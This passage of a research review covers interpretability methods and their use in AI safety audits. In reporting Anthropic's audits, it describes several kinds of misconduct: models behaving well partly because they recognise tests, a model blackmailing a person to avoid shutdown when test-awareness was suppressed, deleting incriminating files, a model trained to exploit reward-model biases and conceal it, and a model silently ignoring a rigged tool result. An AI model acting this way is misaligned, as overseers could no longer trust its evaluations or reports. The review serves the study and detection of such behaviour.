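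The earlier illustrative calculation started from a 10% chance of a hidden problem. If a method caught 30% of real problems and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower that chance only to about 7.2%. To lower it to 1%, the method would have to catch about 91% of real problems. An alarm, however, would prove that a problem existed. A weak method is therefore much better at finding problems than at ruling them out, and Anthropic's later audits are better supported when they use it to find problems.

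### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic publishes a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and safety test results. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) used SAE features to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in tests of misaligned behaviour (acting against its developers' intentions), but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it thought it was being tested, the results would be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

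The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare the final model with an early version from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the tests of misaligned behaviour, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had increased most. For one set of invented scenarios, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the increase could not have come from the model's remarks about being in a test.

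This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers chose which features to follow up by reading their labels. The same top-ten lists include features for word fragments and for colons in data files. On a test about financial crimes, the feature that increased most was for sexual role-play. An automated system wrote most of the labels, but people rewrote the labels for features of interest.

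A second comparison used the models' predictions, with no features or labels. The researchers exaggerated the difference between a newer and an older model in the score each gives to a possible next token:

amplified score = new + α (new − old)

At α = 0 the amplified model is the new model, and at α = 1 it differs from the old model twice as much as the new model does. The amplified model said it was in a test more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer.

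In the main experiment, the researchers suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. The table shows the results on three tests, with the older Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

| Test | Says it is in a test | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions under suppression | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
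|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the invented scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test significantly less often, though suppressing many of them had little or no effect on its actions. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features with the same strength. This caused a smaller drop in mentions and no misaligned actions, so the result was not simply the effect of any strong disturbance.

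The control suits the SAE features better than it suits the directions from prompt pairs, whose strength the researchers did not standardise in the same way. The card's most striking example, in which the model deletes incriminating files, comes from one of those pairs. Anthropic acknowledged that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning in that case. It also said that the researchers had tuned the strengths ad hoc to get the largest effects without making the output incoherent, and that the field needs more systematic methods. Ameisen and colleagues had described the same problem with exaggerated steering six months earlier.

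Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, based on a positive result with a control. Suppressing that recognition had little or no effect on some tests, which Anthropic took as a good sign that the model is genuinely fairly aligned. This second conclusion depends on the suppression having removed most of the model's awareness of being tested, but on the financial crimes test it reduced the model's remarks about testing only in some cases. If awareness is spread over many narrow features, as we would expect from feature splitting, the suppression may have left much of it in place.

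A comparison with the early version of the model better supports the second conclusion. Suppressing the same directions in the early version caused more misaligned actions than in the final model, and in some cases more than Sonnet 4 took. Training apparently improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

The researchers also tested whether the features matter without steering. They took 1,000 responses from the early version, ten for each of 100 scenarios, and used the activity of four features to classify them. The features were modestly good at identifying responses that mentioned a test. Among the other responses, they distinguished aligned from misaligned ones better than chance, but only weakly, and they did worse when the researchers used only the prompts. Anthropic stressed that the features do not explain most of the variation. This qualifies the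 steering results, because a feature can change behaviour when steered strongly and still account for little of what the model ordinarily does.

Anthropic called the work an initial effort and said it did not yet understand the mechanism, but that circuit-finding methods might reveal it. It still recommended making audits of model internals a standard part of safety testing before release. This is compatible with the March 2025 warning, as long as nobody takes a clean audit to mean that a model is safe.

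### From case studies to monitoring

Anthropic next made major use of the methods in February 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the abstract, the company "experimented with" attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The company again suppressed evaluation awareness, this time also in tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge, and looked at emotion-related features during "answer thrashing", in which the model keeps writing an answer that its own calculations contradict.

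Interpretability had a limited role in the formal release decision. As evidence for the model's safety level, Anthropic lists automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, expert attempts to misuse it, and outside assessments, but not interpretability. This is reasonable because the safety level depends on dangerous capabilities, which behavioural tests measure more directly.

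The card was cautious about evaluation awareness. Opus 4.6 said less often than its predecessor that it was in a test. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls this apparent improvement confounded, because analysis inside and outside the company suggested that the model could often recognise a test without saying so. The problem continued with Claude Sonnet 5, whose June 2026 system card reports that the model talks about being in a test significantly more than earlier models did.

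For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic moved from studying selected cases to monitoring. *Section 4b*, in an online digest of the model's system card, describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and used SAE features to check them for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), deception and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the digest, adds that the researchers used gradients, which estimate how a small change in a feature would affect the output, to identify which features had a causal effect on it.

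Monitoring depends more on a feature's sensitivity than a case study does. A flag gives someone a reason to read a transcript, and a false alarm only wastes the reader's time. But the features the team tested in July 2024 did not activate on most of the text closest to their concepts. If a deception feature misses text at a similar rate, a training run with few flags may still contain a lot of deception.

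### Too many features, and features that look alike

Even when SAE features worked, they were hard to use on long transcripts. In the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson wrote that studying transcripts with SAE features "continues to be unwieldy" despite several workarounds. An SAE describes one token at a time, so a turn of 1,000 tokens with 100 active features on each gives 100,000 activations to read. Many of these concern syntax or word choice rather than safety.

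To address this, they averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and trained an SAE on the average. The same turn then has 100 active features in total. They tried this on the middle layer of an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

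Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two kinds of SAE on two tasks. In the first, it used the features to pick the right turn out of ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain specific phrases from the turn. In the second, it chose which set of features described a turn more completely, and it preferred the turn-averaged set 77% of the time.

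The new features are evidently better for summarising and worse for detail, which could be a serious drawback in an audit. If a concept is active with strength 1 on five tokens out of 1,000, its average strength is only 0.005, so a single deceptive sentence in a long answer may barely affect the average. An auditor could use turn-averaged features to decide which turns to read, but would still need another method to find brief events within them.

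Even with a short list of features, it is hard to tell which ones matter. The note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* examined this problem in a safety test where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses to take part. The researchers found several features related to desperation, with similar labels, and boosted each in turn, but only one made the model blackmail the person.

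That feature was also the only one whose connections to later features suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing it. The researchers ranked the connections after weighting them by how often the two features fire together, which reduces the influence of the interference weights that make raw connections hard to read. But their ranking test on ten groups of features had shown that such connections help only modestly in picking out the right feature.

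A monitor built on the wrong desperation feature would flag conversations about desperate people and could miss a desperate model. The Sonnet 4.5 audit had partly guarded against this mistake by suppressing the features it used and observing the model's behavior.

### Natural language autoencoders

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone. They doubted that cross-layer transcoders were the best long-term way to understand models. They thought it quite likely that they would share "significantly different methods", and did so within 14 months.

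Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary prose. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a short text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average of

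‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that a text from which another model can recover the activation must contain much of the activation's information.

An NLA avoids some of the limits of SAEs. An SAE can describe an activation only as a sum of features from a fixed list, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that the list has unpredictable gaps in coverage and that each feature takes work to interpret. An NLA isn't limited to a fixed list, and its output needs no labels. But its loss, like an SAE's, rewards reconstruction rather than truth, and its texts leave 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

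The loss does not require z to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbalizer on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. The NLA therefore starts out imitating one model's guesses about another's thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

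NLAs helped researchers diagnose a problem during the audit of Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages, in one case before the prompt had mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They then found such examples in the data.

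In another case from the audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph, an older method than the NLA, supported this. The "ends with 91" features were already active on the original problem and outweighed the "ends in 92" features from the tool's result. Without the attention repair of July 2025, though, such a graph would not show why the model attended more to its own answer.

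The checks are necessary because NLAs produce false claims. On a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme are more reliable than claims about its details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs on neighbouring tokens. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims. These findings all concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Auditors care about claims about what the model was thinking, which nobody can check as directly.

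The researchers therefore tested claims about evaluation awareness indirectly. They made test prompts more realistic, steered the model toward or away from awareness, and compared tests with real use. The NLA's measurements generally moved in the expected direction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of awareness in 26% of coding problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

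These percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the explanation for any one of them suggested awareness. If the grader wrongly flagged just one explanation in a thousand, this rule would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The rule can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the NLA found less of it than the model expressed in words, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the passage where it did so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

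The hardest test was an auditing game in which an AI auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of a model's habits. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

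In earlier work, auditors succeeded with an SAE only if its training data included the invented documents that had taught the model about these biases. With an SAE trained on general text, they found features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA was also trained on general text, but it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it began with some of what that model had learned. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA and no access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without an NLA, even those with other interpretability tools.

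This is a clear improvement, but auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. If a method caught only 15% of real problems, a clean result would lower the 10% from the earlier illustration to 8.6%. An auditor might notice that something is wrong without finding the root cause. On the other hand, the researchers chose a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located features for these biases. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

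Another new limit is the compute an NLA needs. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, while SAE features take little enough compute to use at scale. An NLA is also a black box, so nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a statement or whether the verbalizer added an inference of its own. It describes what the model represents at one point but not the algorithm that produced that representation, which transcoders were meant to reveal.

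### The Jacobian lens and the global workspace

The second new method, from July 2026, is cheaper and closer to the model's own computation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. They used the Jacobian, the same table of small effects that the team had used to compare mixtures of linear transforms with transcoders. This time it measures how a change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position or a later one:

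J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The average covers positions and a thousand prompts, so it captures what an activation usually leads the model to output across contexts. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's output step gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens and call the patterns it identifies the J-space. They compare the J-space to the global workspace, a small shared store that many specialised processes can read, which some neuroscientists propose exists in the brain.

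These patterns can affect the model's answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes an experiment with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears in the lens partway through the model, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

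The lens needs no dictionary, so it has no dead features and no concepts that split as the dictionary grows. Each direction already has a word attached. The lens also needs no replacement model, so researchers don't have to worry that a substitute network computes differently from the original. But its averaged Jacobian only linearly approximates the layers it skips, and the lens does not show which earlier steps put a concept in the J-space. Researchers still need something like an attribution graph for that.

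Researchers also applied the method to Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. The model never resorted to blackmail without intervention, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed patterns related to evaluation awareness. The result supports the system card's first conclusion, that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. It also shows why the lack of any effect on the financial crimes test gave little reassurance about other situations.

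The researchers also applied the lens to the model from the auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem, and never appeared for a normally trained model. The tasks are too different to compare this apparently much better result with the NLA's 12% to 15%. The researchers knew the hidden goal and counted two words they had chosen in advance, while the auditors had to discover the goal.

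The paper describes the lens's own limits at length. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text that the model reads) appears as two separate words, and some abstract concepts may not appear clearly at all. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" does not show how the concepts relate. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and some readings in later layers make no sense to the researchers.

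Most of the model's work also takes place outside the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of its internal activity, according to Anthropic. Without the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps. A harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might therefore never enter the J-space. For this reason, the researchers do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there. They regard the lens as an addition to other methods.

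Such additions help more when the methods miss different problems. Suppose three methods each catch 30% of real problems. A clean result from all three lowers a 10% chance of a hidden problem to about 3.7% if their misses are independent, but only to 7.2% if they all miss the same problems. The auditing game suggests that NLAs and SAEs miss partly different problems. But NLAs and the Jacobian lens both depend on what a model can put into words, so both might miss a problem that it cannot express.

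## What other research groups did with the methods and their caveats

Researchers outside Anthropic can learn about a limit from Anthropic's disclosure or discover it themselves. The disclosure influenced later work if that work cites the disclosed limit and its researchers changed their design because of it after the disclosure. If only the timing fits, they may have found the limit independently, since anyone who trains an SAE soon encounters reconstruction error. This strict test misses people who acted on a caveat without citing it.

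### The circuit-tracer library

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, which Anthropic published on 29 May 2025, announced a public library for making attribution graphs of open models. Two members of Anthropic's Fellows Program, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, added the library to the site so that people could make graphs without programming. The announcement's only caveat about the graphs is the bracketed word in its statement that they "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

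Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give fuller warnings in *circuit-tracer*. They write that the graphs often fail to capture features relevant to attention, and that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of the influence comes from error nodes. The library includes error nodes in its graphs, as the original method does. Their limitations passage does not mention mechanistic faithfulness, but the library lets users check a graph by steering features in the model.

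The choice of transcoders depended more on how hard they were to train than on any disclosed limit. The first release used per-layer transcoders, including a set Google DeepMind had already trained for Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and colleagues later added cross-layer transcoders for two small models, noting that these give sparser circuits but are harder to train. Users can therefore make both kinds of graph for Gemma 2 2B and compare them, which is one way to notice a step the cross-layer transcoder has skipped.

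As a demonstration, they repeated the experiment on the capital of Texas with Gemma 2 2B. The graph again contained "Texas" features between Dallas and Austin. The researchers set these features to −4 times their original activation and the "California" features to 10 times their activation on a prompt about Oakland. The model's probability for "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The experiment reproduced the original finding in a different model, but needed the exaggerated steering that Ameisen and colleagues had described as a weakness.

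The circuit-tracer library also makes it easier to rely on a single example, because it needs only one prompt, whereas earlier tools required a dataset of prompts and a measure of success. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to combine several graphs into a general account of a task.

The library meets the citation and timing conditions, but Ameisen and Lindsey are among the paper's four authors. So it is better evidence that Anthropic passed its caveats on to users than that outsiders responded to them.

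### Attention tracing on Neuronpedia

Ameisen and colleagues disclosed in March 2025 that their graphs don't explain why a model attends where it does, and Kamath and colleagues published a partial remedy that July. In April 2026, about a year after the disclosure, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the public tool Neuronpedia could make graphs with attention nodes for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

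The method comes from the research group OpenMOSS, which extended Anthropic's circuit tracing with a component called low-rank sparse attention. Each attention node stands for a feature of this component. When a user selects a node, the site lists which features at the two positions contributed most to the attention between them, individually and in pairs. On the Aunt Sally prompt, this list should show why the model attended to the first "Sally", which the original graph left unexplained.

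Anthropic's disclosure may well have influenced OpenMOSS, which later built on the method and added the part that Anthropic had described as missing. However, the Neuronpedia announcement doesn't cite the disclosed limit as the reason for the addition or report how many more prompts the new graphs explain. A month later, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic still described the problem as unsolved.

### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

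Most attribution graphs are hard to check because nobody knows the model's true circuit. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a task whose circuit researchers already partly knew. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this to MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

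Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, of which about 79 were active on a token. It reports a token accuracy of 59% and calls this consistent with Anthropic's results, although Anthropic's 50% came from filtered prompts. The researchers made a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the most influential features, and calculated how strongly each one promotes every possible answer t:

score(t) = uₜ · Σ a wₗ, summed over the layers the feature writes to

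Here a is the feature's activation, wₗ is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and uₜ is the direction that makes the model output t. They repeated the calculation for about 100 prompts with different starting years.

Several features promoted larger years, as expected. But the feature that contributed most to the answer "18" mainly favoured years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which is wrong for the task. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones and also responded to phrases such as "pros and cons".

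The features also looked different depending on how the researchers examined them. In ordinary text, the feature that favoured years above 60 seemed to respond to the later dates in a sequence, but the scores hardly depended on the starting year. Goodfire could not explain this, but suggests that the scores leave out interactions between features and that selecting features with several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

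CLTs recovered something related to the known mechanism with much less manual work, but in a more fragmented form. The neurons Hanna, Liu and Variengien found come closer to a general rule, while some CLT features look like entries in a lookup table. This is a replication rather than a case of influence, because Goodfire did not change the method in response to a disclosed limit.

### The joint report of August 2025

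Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind brought these efforts together in a joint report. They write that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, along with uninterpretable components and missing pieces. Most of the replications used small models, whose behaviours were often less interesting than those of Claude 3.5 Haiku. By the time of the report, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

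In one replication, models appeared to find a rhyme for "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a feature for the rhyme itself. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model really combines these rough rules or the transcoder had split a single rule into several features, which is known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues had the same uncertainty about "during".

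The joint report also describes a less familiar limit of transcoders, which can "shatter" geometric structure in a model's representations. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark had found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. A simplified version uses a circle with ten equally spaced digits, 36 degrees apart. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of 5. For every pair of digits, adding the angles gives the last digit of their sum.

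Attribution graphs of addition show separate features for combinations such as "6 + 9". These features can give the right answer for each pair without revealing the rule that connects the pairs. The training loss rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not for preserving the circle on which the model arranges numbers. Lindsey and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace because the graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. They also report that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

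The researchers then tried to improve the transcoders, mainly on GPT-2, and compared the results by replacement score over 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, but not dramatically. Their shorter paths also raise this score, even when those paths skip a real step in the model's computation.

The researchers tried adding a direct linear connection to each PLT. Reconstruction improved, but the replacement score generally did not, perhaps because the connection also carried errors from earlier layers. They also tried training all the transcoders together so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's, hoping to make error nodes less important. The difference between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on their measure, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to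 0.705, and they dropped the idea.

The attempt to reduce error nodes is the clearest case among these works of a disclosure changing what researchers tried. The team included people from Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode as well as from Anthropic and its Fellows Program. They refer readers to the limits in the original paper and name error nodes as an obstacle. They tried a new training method partly to reduce these nodes, but it didn't work.

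### Google DeepMind's move away from SAEs

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in a collection of informal notes, similar in format to Circuits Updates. The notes appeared within days of *Circuit Tracing*, so their experiments cannot be a response to that paper.

The researchers wanted to test SAEs on a task that matters to people who don't care about interpretability. They chose detecting harmful requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that did not appear in the training set. The test also included prompts that look harmful but aren't, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a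 harmful text.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the new prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation vector and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A classifier that uses only a few features for relevant concepts should be less prone to this.

The linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Those that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

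Part of the reason was reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, so the SAE had evidently discarded information about harmful intent. If the 0.048 is also a difference in AUROC, the probe's chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from about 0.1% to about 5%.

SAEs were useful for finding problems in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which distinguished the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other differences before the comparison. The corrections probably helped the linear probe too, so the results understate what the SAEs contributed.

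Smith and colleagues doubted that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, would transform interpretability any time soon, and thought the field had invested too much in them. They did not call SAEs useless or rule out returning to them, but they planned to work instead on comparing models, on models trained to be deceptive, and on models that reason before answering.

### The other negative results

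Google DeepMind's decision also relied on work by other researchers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model toward it. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

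score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer scores 0 if any of its ratings is 0, so one that makes no sense gets no credit for mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. The table gives average scores for some of the methods.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
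| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference-in-means method takes the average activation when the concept is present and subtracts the average when it is absent. It doesn't need an SAE, but it did better than one on both tasks.

The last two rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature that best separated their examples, the SAE performed nearly as well as the other methods. They acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But choosing features this way did not improve steering, so bad labels cannot explain all of the SAE's poor results.

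Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study of feature steering, and work by others, for the finding that stronger steering damages a model's other abilities. Their relevance rating measures this damage, but they don't attribute that choice to Anthropic. The citation and timing fit the test for influence, but it's unclear why they designed the rating this way.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 datasets, concentrating on situations where they thought SAEs might help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. In most of these tests, they chose whichever method did best on validation data and measured whether adding SAEs to the ordinary methods available improved the results. This avoids rewarding SAEs for occasional wins that nobody could have predicted.

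With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. In the harder situations it chose SAEs for up to 40 datasets, again without a meaningful improvement. The researchers also tested earlier suggestions by Bricken and others at Anthropic that SAEs can find problems in a dataset and detect properties spread over several tokens. SAEs could do both, but so could simpler methods once the researchers had improved them.

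In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers described their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. They also doubted that lower reconstruction loss improves results on useful tasks, which is consistent with Conerly and colleagues' April 2024 caveat.

These negative results are less independent than they seem. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the Google DeepMind notes and Kantamneni and colleagues' study of 113 datasets. AxBench came from a separate group, but all three relied mainly on SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma 2. Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their core tests on a Llama model with SAEs from another group, which makes it less likely that one bad set of SAEs caused the negative results.

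### Whether Anthropic's disclosures contributed

In the discussion of the Google DeepMind post, a team member gave a fuller list of reasons for the decision. They cited failed attempts at useful tasks, flaws in SAEs including absorption, missing features and low sensitivity, and a shortage of convincing successes. Anthropic had published measurements of missing features and low sensitivity in 2024, and Chanin and colleagues had described absorption independently of Anthropic.

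Anthropic's disclosures may therefore have made the team more sceptical. But the team doesn't credit them for its decision to give SAEs a lower priority, and its main evidence came from its own experiments and parallel work elsewhere. It seems to have reached the decision mostly independently of the disclosures. Anthropic's positive claims may also have influenced the decision more than its caveats did, because high expectations made these results disappointing.

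### In defence of SAEs

Sam Marks, whose *Sparse Feature Circuits* had used SAE features to remove unwanted cues from a classifier, disputed what the harmful-intent experiment tested. He argued that it tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few understandable concepts, which might not be true even if the SAE decomposed activations perfectly.

The Google DeepMind researcher replied that to be useful in practice, SAEs should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The researcher would have accepted a slightly worse result, but thought such a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. This seems a fair judgement about usefulness, but it is weaker evidence about whether SAE features match the model's own concepts.

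Another reader made the related point that the model's concept of "harmful" may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. A linear probe can learn the labellers' definition directly, while an SAE is supposed to find the model's. A fairer test might therefore be whether SAE features can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

Marks also thought that the success of simple methods should sometimes lower expectations for interpretability as a whole. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, he and others had removed a classifier's reliance on gender without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks conceded that this made the result less impressive, but he still thought interpretability could help where people know what they want to remove but cannot collect the data to isolate it.

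Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reconcile the evidence differently. They argue that the negative results come from tasks where people already know the concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs. Many simpler methods exist for these tasks. SAEs are more promising when people don't know which concept they are looking for, because they provide a list to search. In one study, researchers used SAEs to find concepts that predict which headlines readers click on.

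Peng and colleagues count *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* among the positive results. It contains unexpected mechanisms, such as the features for planned rhymes. But Lindsey and colleagues described their cases in the paper as a biased sample, so the cases are weaker evidence than a benchmark with hundreds of concepts. The cases also don't show whether a method that needs fewer resources would have found the same mechanisms.

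### The dispute in 2026

The steering results from AxBench now look too pessimistic. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that fire often in posts with a tag such as "baseball" and rarely in others, and kept only the best matches. They also chose a steering strength for each feature. With tags from several of the sites, SAEs steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

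The comparison with LoRA is somewhat biased in favour of SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had already found a good feature, while the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Still, the study shows that people can steer much better with SAEs than AxBench suggested if they know which features to use.

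Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to tags with a version of the F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × specificity × sensitivity / (specificity + sensitivity)

The illustrative neuroscience feature from the discussion of sensitivity, with 95% specificity and 9.5% sensitivity, would score only about 0.17 on the ordinary version of the formula. The formula thus penalises low sensitivity, the problem Anthropic's team had measured in July 2024. But Jørgensen and Hansen credit the approach to earlier work by Leo Gao, Wes Gurnee and others, so by the test set out earlier, this is not evidence that Anthropic's note influenced them.

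*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also casts doubt on the usual measures of SAE quality. It compares trained SAEs with versions in which some parameters stay at or near their random starting values. When the random feature directions could change only slightly, reconstruction was about as good as in ordinary SAEs, and sometimes better. On classifiers that used five features, the partly random versions were only 3% to 8% behind. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own concepts, though the results don't show that trained features are meaningless.

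One response is to test SAEs on data whose correct features are known. Lin and colleagues describe SynthSAEBench, David Chanin's set of about 16,000 artificial features for this purpose. However, an SAE that recovers artificial features may still fail on a language model.

The case for SAEs in 2026 is therefore narrower than the one that made them popular. SAEs can help people find concepts they had not thought of, and steering with well-chosen features works reasonably well. Simpler methods are usually still better for detecting concepts people can already name.

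### How later studies use the graphs and transcoders

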